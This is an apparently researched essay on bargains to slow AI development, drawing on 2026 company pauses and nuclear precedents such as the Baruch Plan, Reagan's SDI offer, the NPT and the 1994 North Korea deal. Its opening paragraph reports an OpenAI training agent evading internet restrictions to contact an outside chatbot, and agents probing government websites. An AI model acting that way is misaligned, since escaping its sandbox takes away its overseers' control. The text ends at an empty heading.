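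OpenAI soon stopped work on a larger scale. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the reason was a failure to control the agents. The Chinese business news service 第一财经 (Yicai), in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), later reported OpenAI's statement that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

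President Trump and six technology companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, appoint outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord does not require them to slow AI development. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump presented it as a way for the industry to police itself, and on the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord could still make a later agreement on the pace of development easier to check, since auditors who already work with a company would be well placed to notice a hidden training run.

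### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced Anthropic's next pause, which did not follow an accident, on 30 November in a second part of his essay. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous collection of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives safety and security concerns as the reason for the delay.

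*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes Amodei's reasons for the pause. He said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend, and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run it. He also said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

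The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety-related work and was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. It began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

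Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that did not slow down, a six-week delay could cut its lead in half.

UA.News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 16% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay. A broker had also recommended the shares that day, and the company had joined a stock index that many funds follow, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Anthropic already had the proceeds of its flotation when it made the announcement. A company that still needed to persuade investors to fund its next model might have found it much harder to delay for six weeks.

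Slowing down may also make financial sense. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that investors would more easily see a route to profit if AI companies stopped spending billions on an endless race. A company might then slow down to save money soon, which is closer to the short-termism in Graham and colleagues' survey than to a bargain over future wealth. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry should slow down. Nvidia earns money from the data centres that AI developers build, so its interests differ from theirs.

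Critics suspect another commercial motive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds this unconvincing, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and much of society is wary of the companies. New rules could favour established companies even if those companies' safety concerns are sincere. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but he left it to regulators to decide where the frontier begins.

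### Making rivals slow down too

In his second essay, Amodei calls for legislation because a voluntary pause leaves other companies free to continue. He proposes that companies assess risks before each new training run, submit their models to outside testing and report serious incidents. Regulators could block a model they considered too dangerous. The law would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself and how far companies can advance without adequate safeguards.

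One of his proposals would slow AI development directly by making a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Regulators could extend the wait, and there would be limited exceptions for safety work. Without such a rule, a company that finishes first can use its new model to widen its lead. The wait would give rivals time to catch up, making a narrow win less valuable.

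The rule would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei believes American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but repeated waits would add up.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the same day, calling for a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving to the next level, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. To measure the levels, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to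 compare. This would make it easier for companies to argue that they had not reached the limit.

OpenAI also wants common rules because careful companies could otherwise lose to reckless ones. But a private agreement to slow down might break competition law, since rivals who jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Legislation would settle that question and bind companies that don't want to join.

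### Did the prospect of abundance slow anyone?

The companies attributed these pauses to hacking incidents, model theft, weak alignment and the need for regulation. None cited an expected share of later abundance. Public explanations can leave out private motives, especially when a company is trying to influence legislation, but the companies' attitude to delay also suggests that they weren't counting on such a share. If Anthropic expected a generous share of the wealth from AI whoever won, losing its lead would matter much less. Yet it made pausing depend on having a lead, and Amodei treated six weeks as a serious sacrifice. OpenAI also considered the ground it lost in September a real setback.

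Future wealth may have encouraged caution in a different way. A company worth $1.5 trillion, mostly because of profits it is expected to earn, has much to lose if someone steals its best model or an accident leads a government to shut it down. Patience then supports safety, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But because the company is protecting its own future profits, this kind of patience gives it no reason to accept second place in return for a share of a rival's future profits.

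In its November statement, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future. If the company meant this, it would give up the abundance altogether to avoid that danger, and its reason for stopping would not be the offer of a larger share.

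## Two American offers to the Soviet Union: the Baruch Plan and shared missile defence

The United States twice offered the Soviet Union a share in a technology in which it was ahead, if the Soviets accepted limits first. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, and in the 1980s President Reagan promised to share a future defence against missiles. Both offers were more about safety than wealth, but like a bargain over AI, they raised the question of whether a rival will give something up now for a promise that the leader would keep years later.

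### An international owner for atomic energy

In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US State Department asked a committee to work out what the United States should propose to the commission. Dean Acheson, a senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, headed the committee. Most of the ideas came from its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

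*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants believed inspections alone would not be enough. The same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who found a mine or a reactor would have to guess what its owners intended. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work, so that such work by anyone else would itself be a warning.

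The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none of them would be defenceless if the system collapsed. This shared power as well as benefits, because a government could seize the plants on its own soil and start making bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal, thought this might take a year.

Many people in 1946 expected atomic energy to provide cheap electricity, new medicines and better crops. Under the plan, countries could run their own power stations and research reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. But such denaturing is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, so the civilian benefits would have been harder to separate from military power than the consultants thought. The consultants hoped the Authority would soon let scientists use small reactors and radioactive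 tracers, which show how a substance moves through a living body. Large amounts of electricity would take much longer.

### Who had to move first

According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority had to begin by taking control of raw materials. The consultants left much of the remaining timetable to negotiation. They thought the order of the steps could determine whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once accepted.

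The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also reassured American readers that the United States would give up its advantages slowly. It would reveal some theoretical knowledge during the talks, more when the Authority began work, and its knowledge of weapons last. The early disclosures might save a rival about a year, or no time at all. The bomb factories would stay in the United States, which would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition. These terms gave the Soviet government good reason to worry.

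Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He wanted severe punishments for violations, with no great-power veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that once an adequate system of control was in effective operation, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy. He gave no date, and Congress would have to agree. But one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

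Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could continue making bombs through most of the process. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a recent LessWrong essay on lessons for superintelligent AI, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise".

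The United States could also reverse its concession more easily than the Soviet Union could. American scientists would still know how to rebuild the bombs they had destroyed, but once American officers knew where Soviet mines were, the Soviet Union could not make that information secret again. This mattered because several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and military planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they lacked intelligence, much of which inspections would have provided.

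### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his own plan on 19 June. It would ban atomic weapons immediately and require countries to destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Control would come afterwards, through a committee under the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

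Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would lose its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any. Soviet courts would decide what to do about any Soviet officials who broke the ban. American leaders were also relying on the bomb to deter an invasion of Western Europe, because they had sent most of their wartime army home. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think the Soviet government proposed the plan mainly for propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it.

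Baruch focused on removing the veto, which probably mattered less than the order of the steps. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the control system broke down, cooperation in the United Nations would break down too, so a veto would make little difference. Wallace argued that the other countries would then be free to respond to a violation as they saw fit, even by going to war. But Baruch had little room to compromise, because he had repeatedly told the American public that removing the veto was essential.

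In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No system of control could work without Soviet participation, so the abstentions were enough to defeat the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The order of the steps or Stalin's aims

Some accounts attribute the plan's failure to the order of its steps, while others hold that Stalin would have rejected any version. An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that, compared with refusing the plan, the Soviet Union would gain 100 if it were completed and lose 40 if the Americans walked away after the survey. It should accept if it thinks the Americans have more than about a 29% chance of finishing. If the United States agreed to stop making bombs when the survey began, the Soviet loss from a breakdown might fall to 15,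 and the threshold would fall to about 13%. A fairer order can therefore make up for much distrust, but it can't help if Stalin would rather have his own bomb than see the plan completed.

Stalin probably preferred to have his own bomb. He fully committed to building one after Hiroshima, seems to have had little fear of an arms race, and opposed letting in foreign inspectors under any arrangement. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

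Gromyko's explanation forty years later combines the two views. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin understood that President Truman would not give up American bombs either. If Stalin wanted a bomb partly because he expected the United States to keep its own, a different order of steps might have given him less reason to refuse. An early halt to American production would at least have tested this, and it would have been a real concession, since the United States still had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

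Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They conclude that there were more than enough causes to make the plan fail. The order of the steps would have been a serious obstacle even for a more willing Soviet leader, but changing it would probably not have persuaded Stalin.

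The promised electricity and medicines played little part in the dispute. A government that feared an atomic attack had little reason to weigh cheap power against its security. It could also reject the offer and build its own bomb within a few years. Under Powell's condition for a peaceful bargain, the United States had to offer at least as much as the Soviet Union could gain by doing so.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

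In March 1983, Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to destroy nuclear missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Within a week he suggested that a future president could give the Soviet Union the same defence, to show that neither side still needed its missiles. He repeated the idea in a 1984 election debate, where his opponent, Walter Mondale, strongly objected to giving the Soviets such advanced technology.

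Reagan meant the offer to answer the fear that a country with a good missile defence might attack first and rely on the defence to stop whatever missiles its victim had left. Partly because of this fear, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to severe limits on such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. If both countries had the same defence, neither could use it to gain this advantage. Reagan made the offer directly to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, when they met in Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find it credible.

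Reagan then tried to turn the promise into a treaty. He proposed it to Gorbachev in a letter of 25 July 1986 and described it publicly to the United Nations that September. Both sides would sign immediately but limit themselves to research, development and testing until the end of 1991. If either then decided to deploy a defence, it would have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. The two sides would have two years to agree on the plan. If they failed, either could deploy after six months' notice.

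The treaty would therefore have required the leader to negotiate about sharing, but not to share. If the Soviet Union found an American offer inadequate, the United States could have waited two and a half years and deployed the system alone.

### What the two leaders said at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev opened with a package of concessions. He proposed that each side halve its long-range nuclear weapons and that both remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories during that time.

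Reagan answered that afternoon. According to the American State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the United States would immediately agree to a treaty committing it to share the benefits of missile defence, along with eliminating ballistic missiles. He argued that if neither side had ballistic missiles, nobody could use a defence to support a first strike with them. Gorbachev asked what would happen if the missiles were gone but nuclear-armed bombers remained. Reagan had already argued that bombers were too slow for a surprise attack and would face strong Soviet air defences.

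The next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, Reagan said the United States had proposed a "binding Treaty" on sharing research that showed promise for defence. He said it would share out of self-interest, because a technology available to everyone would threaten no one. A government that planned to give up its missiles would need to know whether it would receive the research or the benefits of defence. Sharing research could mean giving Soviet engineers the designs, while sharing the benefits might mean an American system that also protected Soviet cities.

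Gorbachev had a simpler objection. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot*, relaying another newspaper's account, quotes him telling Reagan, "You don’t even share oil and gas technology with us." In the best-known version of the exchange, he also mentions machine tools and milking machines. Reagan's government had worked hard to withhold such goods. In 1982, it even tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

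This inference was reasonable but not conclusive. Selling oil equipment would have earned American companies money and given away little of military value. If the United States refused to do that, it was hard to believe it would later share one of its most valuable military secrets. Reagan could reply that oil equipment only strengthened the Soviet economy, while a shared defence would also make Americans safer by calming Soviet fears. But whatever Reagan intended, future presidents would have had strong reasons to withhold the computers and sensors for missile defence, because they would have improved other Soviet weapons too.

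The final American text, which appears in part in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), would have committed both sides to the ABM Treaty for ten years while permitted research, development and testing continued. They would halve their strategic arms in the first five years and eliminate their remaining ballistic missiles in the next five. After that, either side could deploy a missile defence without having to share it. The American delegation left Reagan's promise to share out of the text even on the last afternoon, when it was trying to save the summit.

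The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that SDI stay in the laboratory. Making the History of 1989 reports that Reagan expected Congress to stop funding the programme under such a limit. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Gorbachev said afterwards that Washington was seeking military superiority through SDI. The promise to share SDI was meant to remove this suspicion and failed to do so, though it did not cause the deadlock.

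### When the share would have arrived

Under Reagan's final proposal, the Soviet Union would have eliminated its missiles by the end of 1996 and could have received a shared defence only after that. This order would have made the defence less valuable to the Soviet Union, because the United States would have had no missiles left by then. Reagan compared keeping the defence to keeping a gas mask after the abolition of poison gas, in case someone cheated or a madman built new missiles. If the technology never came, the Soviet Union would already have given up most of its leverage over the United States.

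The United States had its own reasons to share missile defence late. If it had revealed how the defence worked while the Soviet Union still had missiles, Soviet engineers could have used the designs to find ways through it. Sharing was therefore safest when the Soviet Union needed the defence least and was least able to insist on it. A leader in AI could face a similar problem with sharing AI-based cyberdefence if knowing how it worked helped a rival attack it.

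Reagan could not have kept his promise to share missile defence himself, since he had to leave office in January 1989. He told Gorbachev at Reykjavik that the next generation would reap the benefits when both of them were gone. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and in 1993 President Clinton's administration ended SDI without having deployed the shield Reagan had described. If the Soviet government had given up its missiles in return for a share in this technology, it would have been waiting for a shield that the United States never built.

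### Comparing the two offers

In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, but Americans disagreed about how long this lead would last. Two of the government's senior science advisers had predicted in 1944 that another country could catch up within about four years. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants expected the situation to change profoundly in five to twenty years, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The monopoly ended four years after Hiroshima. Officials who believed they had a long lead saw less reason to trade it away, so they protected an advantage that would soon disappear. In 1986, by contrast, the two countries had roughly equal nuclear forces. The American lead was in a missile defence that did not yet exist, and Gorbachev could respond to it by keeping his missiles.

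Both offers made it easier to check compliance by the Soviet Union, which was behind, than by the United States, which was ahead. Inspectors could have counted Soviet uranium mines under the Baruch Plan, or Soviet missiles as crews destroyed them under Reagan's offer. But in the early stages of the Baruch Plan, they would have had nothing to check on the American side, because the United States would only have promised to act in the last stage. If the United States had later shared its missile defence, Soviet engineers would have struggled to tell whether they had received the best version.

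The United States had no record of sharing that gave the Soviets reason to trust either offer. It had built the atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, then its ally, although the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviets. Less than two months after Baruch's speech, Truman signed a law that cut off most sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The United States began offering civilian nuclear technology abroad on a large scale only after 1953.

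Reagan remembered this period differently. At Reykjavik he told Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its bombs when nobody else had any, and that it could have dictated to the whole world but didn't. Gorbachev moved on to his next question. Reagan was right that the United States had shown restraint, since it did not attack the Soviet Union during its monopoly. But he was asking Gorbachev to believe that the United States would share missile defence, and the 1946 offer had ended without the United States sharing anything.

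An agreement that didn't rely on a promise to share worked better. In 1987, after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries agreed to eliminate those missiles worldwide. Over the next few years they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, while each country's inspectors watched at the other's bases. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States, but each side could see the other destroying its missiles and could have stopped if the other did.

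Zaidi and Dafoe think that rough military parity in 1946 would have made it easier to find a bargain in which both sides gave up similar things. They also warn that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make this harder. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Governments also find it easier to detect nuclear tests than to check what a rival's AI developers are doing. The United States and China might therefore have to agree on matching steps while their capabilities are still close, before one has a lead and the other needs a promise to make up for it.

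## Nuclear power in return for restraint: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the North Korean reactor deal

The Soviet Union accepted neither American offer, so the United States never had to keep its side. Two later nuclear bargains did take effect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most of the world's countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

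### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. The Baruch Plan would have required other countries to accept control before they received much in return. Under Eisenhower's programme, Atoms for Peace, a country could have a reactor fairly soon if it promised to use it peacefully and accepted checks. The United States supplied research reactors to many countries, including Brazil, Iran, Israel and Pakistan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency Eisenhower had proposed, opened in 1957 and became more important as an inspector than as a store of uranium.

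Four articles of the 1968 treaty contain most of the bargain:

- **Article II:** countries without nuclear weapons will not make or acquire them.
- **Article IV:** every member may use nuclear energy peacefully, and members that can help others to do so will cooperate with them.
- **Article V:** countries without nuclear weapons will share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at the lowest possible charge.
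- **Article VI:** all members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

The countries without nuclear weapons had to act first. Their promise not to acquire them took effect when they joined, and they had about two years to bring inspections into force, while Article VI set no date for disarmament. They kept some leverage because a member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and because the treaty's first term ran for only 25 years from 1970.

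In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent. The other members agreed in return for a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. The negotiators met that deadline, but the ban has still not entered into force. Once the treaty was permanent, countries without the bomb could no longer threaten to let it expire, so they had less power to demand progress on disarmament.

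### What the nuclear powers delivered

Treaty members received a lot under Article IV. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes when Nicholas Miller published *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), and most depended on a few foreign suppliers. The IAEA also helps its members use radiation to treat cancer and breed crops.

Suppliers had their own reasons to provide this help. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that they used civil nuclear aid to strengthen alliances and other useful relationships, with very little evidence that they gave it to support non-proliferation. Exporting reactors also earns money. The nuclear powers could therefore keep this promise without giving up much, but they sometimes offered the same benefits to countries that had not accepted the treaty's limits. In 2008, for example, the main exporting countries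 agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

Article V of the treaty, like Reagan's offer to share his missile shield, promised a share in a technology that never became useful. No country received a peaceful nuclear explosion under it. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours or release underground gas. The United States carried out 27 tests for its programme before abandoning it in the 1970s, largely because of radioactive contamination, cost and public opposition. The explosives could also destroy cities, so a country given one to use by itself would have acquired a bomb.

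The record on Article VI is mixed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to a Stockholm research institute cited in Geo News's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and resulted from American and Russian decisions, not bargaining with the treaty's other members. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and some nuclear powers are now enlarging their stockpiles.

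### Reactors, alliances and threats

Nuclear help can also make restraint harder, because training and equipment for a civil programme can be useful for making a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists increased the risk. India, one of Fuhrmann's case studies, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

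Causation may partly run the other way, since a government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to seek reactors and training. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal. Kroenig has linked the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

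Miller pointed out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. He therefore compared countries that had a power reactor running or under construction with those that did not, between 1954 and 2000. The first group had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for the second, but these figures represent only about 4 new programmes in the first group and 11 in the second. After Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, countries with nuclear energy programmes had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

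Both Fuhrmann and Miller could be right. Training and research reactors may spread useful knowledge, while a working nuclear power industry gives a government more to lose. Miller argues that nuclear power attracts foreign intelligence agencies and makes sanctions more expensive. Most power reactors need enriched uranium fuel, and only twelve countries made the fuel rods for them when he was writing. In 1978 the United States began requiring its customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, and the other main exporters did the same in 1992.

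The continuing need for fuel helped enforce Article II. A country that relied on imported fuel might eventually have to shut down its power stations if it built a bomb. A country that had already received everything it needed would not have faced that risk. The nuclear powers faced no comparable loss if they failed to disarm.

Alliances and threats probably did more than the prospect of nuclear electricity to keep countries from building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and inspections to control its allies' nuclear programmes. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold a loan for a power reactor and to reconsider its military support. The loan gave the United States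 extra leverage, but South Korea had more to fear from facing North Korea without its ally. India, Israel and Pakistan, which believed they needed their own weapons, never joined the treaty.

Civil benefits can still persuade a country to make a narrower concession. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up the right to make its own nuclear fuel. By 2024 it had four South Korean-built reactors in operation. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes a later agreement that included the same condition for Taiwan.

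### The treaty after the 2026 review conference

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without one, and Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that three conferences in a row had never failed before. The 2026 conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

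The immediate obstacle to agreement was apparently the United States' insistence on references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also blames the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

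The treaty remains in force, and members plan to review it again in 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) concludes that governments still voice strong support for it but do too little to follow through. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

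Members have a reason to stay in the treaty even though the nuclear powers have not disarmed, because a country that gives up nuclear weapons already benefits if its neighbours do too. By the 2026 conference, North Korea was the only member that had announced its withdrawal.

### The deal with North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 while secretly building reactors that could produce plutonium for weapons. By the end of the decade, its small reactor at Yongbyon could make up to one bomb's worth a year. Lawrence (2020) estimates in *Normalization by Other Means* that two larger reactors under construction would have raised the total to about thirty bombs' worth a year. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal to negotiate with the United States.

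The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The United States promised to arrange the construction of two light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea could keep its own reactors until the new ones were complete, but it had to stop using them almost immediately. The agreement, which the IAEA published as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), set the following schedule:

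| Step | When the two sides promised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors under IAEA monitoring | Within one month | The freeze lasted until December 2002 |
| North Korea receives heavy fuel oil | From early 1995, rising to 500,000 tons a year | Shipments continued, with delays, until November 2002 |
| Both sides reduce barriers to trade | Within three months | The main easing of US sanctions came in 2000 |
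| North Korea and the consortium sign a reactor contract | Within six months, if possible | They signed it in December 1995 |
| North Korea accounts fully for its past nuclear work | Before key nuclear parts arrive | It never did |
| The consortium completes the new reactors | By a target date of 2003 | It never did |
| North Korea finishes dismantling its own reactors | When the new ones are complete | It never did |

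North Korea therefore received the oil long before the reactors, and the United States got the freeze long before dismantlement. Each side could also withhold something if the other stopped cooperating. This sequence was fairer than the Baruch Plan's.

### Why North Korea wanted reactors

Fossil-fuel power stations would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to North Korea's grid. Lawrence thinks North Korea chose reactors because of a commitment problem. Its plutonium programme was the main reason the United States was negotiating with it. If it dismantled the programme in return for a written promise of normal relations, a later American government could ignore that promise.

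A light-water reactor could make the promise more believable because construction accounts for about 70% of the cost of its electricity, so foreign builders who had spent that money would want the reactor to run for decades. North Korea would depend on them for fuel and technical help, and satellites could detect when it shut a reactor down to remove the fuel. Lawrence supports this account with declassified documents and interviews with American officials. North Korea's chief negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, said the proposal was meant to "open up North Korea".

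This explains the choice of reactors better than the idea that North Korea wanted cheap electricity. But the plan depended on someone building the reactors, and the United States avoided paying for most of the work. The consortium responsible for them, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), expected them to cost about $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to pay about 70%, and Japan about $1 billion. The United States paid mainly for fuel oil, so if it abandoned the deal, South Korea and Japan would lose more money on the reactors than it would.

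### Delays and collapse

President Clinton had given North Korea a letter promising to use the full powers of his office to see that it got the reactors. Two and a half weeks after the signing, the Republicans won control of Congress. Many of them opposed the deal. Congress refused to pay for the reactors and argued every year about the oil. The annual cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

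Work on the site began in 1997, but disputes over money and technical arrangements repeatedly slowed it. North Korea added to the delays. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground while carrying spies along the South Korean coast, and in 1998 it fired a rocket over Japan, which led to a temporary suspension of support for the project. Workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, though North Korea had originally expected to receive both reactors by 2003.

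In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly developing a way to enrich uranium for weapons. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The Congressional Research Service reported that KEDO decided in November to stop oil shipments, starting in December. North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the NPT. It restarted the Yongbyon reactor the following month.

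KEDO suspended construction later that year and formally ended the project in 2006, with about a third of the work complete. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

### Who failed first

Lawrence describes two common explanations for the collapse. One is that North Korea never intended to disarm and used the agreement to gain time. The other is that North Korea cheated, but the United States also broke the agreement by failing to deliver the promised benefits on time.

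North Korea's uranium enrichment work is strong evidence that it cheated. The freeze covered only graphite reactors and related facilities, but the Agreed Framework also required North Korea to take steps to carry out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries had promised not to enrich uranium. Enrichment was harder for inspectors to find than plutonium production, and it gave North Korea another possible route to a bomb.

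The evidence that North Korea planned to cheat from the beginning is weaker. North Korea stopped work on two reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of weapons, so it gave up a lot if it only wanted to gain time. Lawrence reports that it began secretly enriching uranium when the deal's reactor project fell behind schedule. This timing suggests that distrust played a part, though North Korea could also have intended to cheat all along and waited for an opportunity.

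The United States had not clearly broken its promise on the reactors by 2002. The framework gave 2003 only as a target, and the United States had promised to arrange the project, not to complete it by then. It was further behind on its promises about trade and political relations. In January 2002, President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". A leaked policy document also named the country as a possible target for American nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The framework called for the United States to assure North Korea that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against it. These events made the remaining promises harder to believe, but they cannot explain why North Korea had already started enrichment work.

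Both sides were therefore preparing for the bargain to fail. American politicians were reluctant to spend money on a country they expected to cheat, and the resulting delays gave North Korea more reason to seek other leverage. Its secret programme then seemed to prove the politicians right.

### The fuel oil and the freeze

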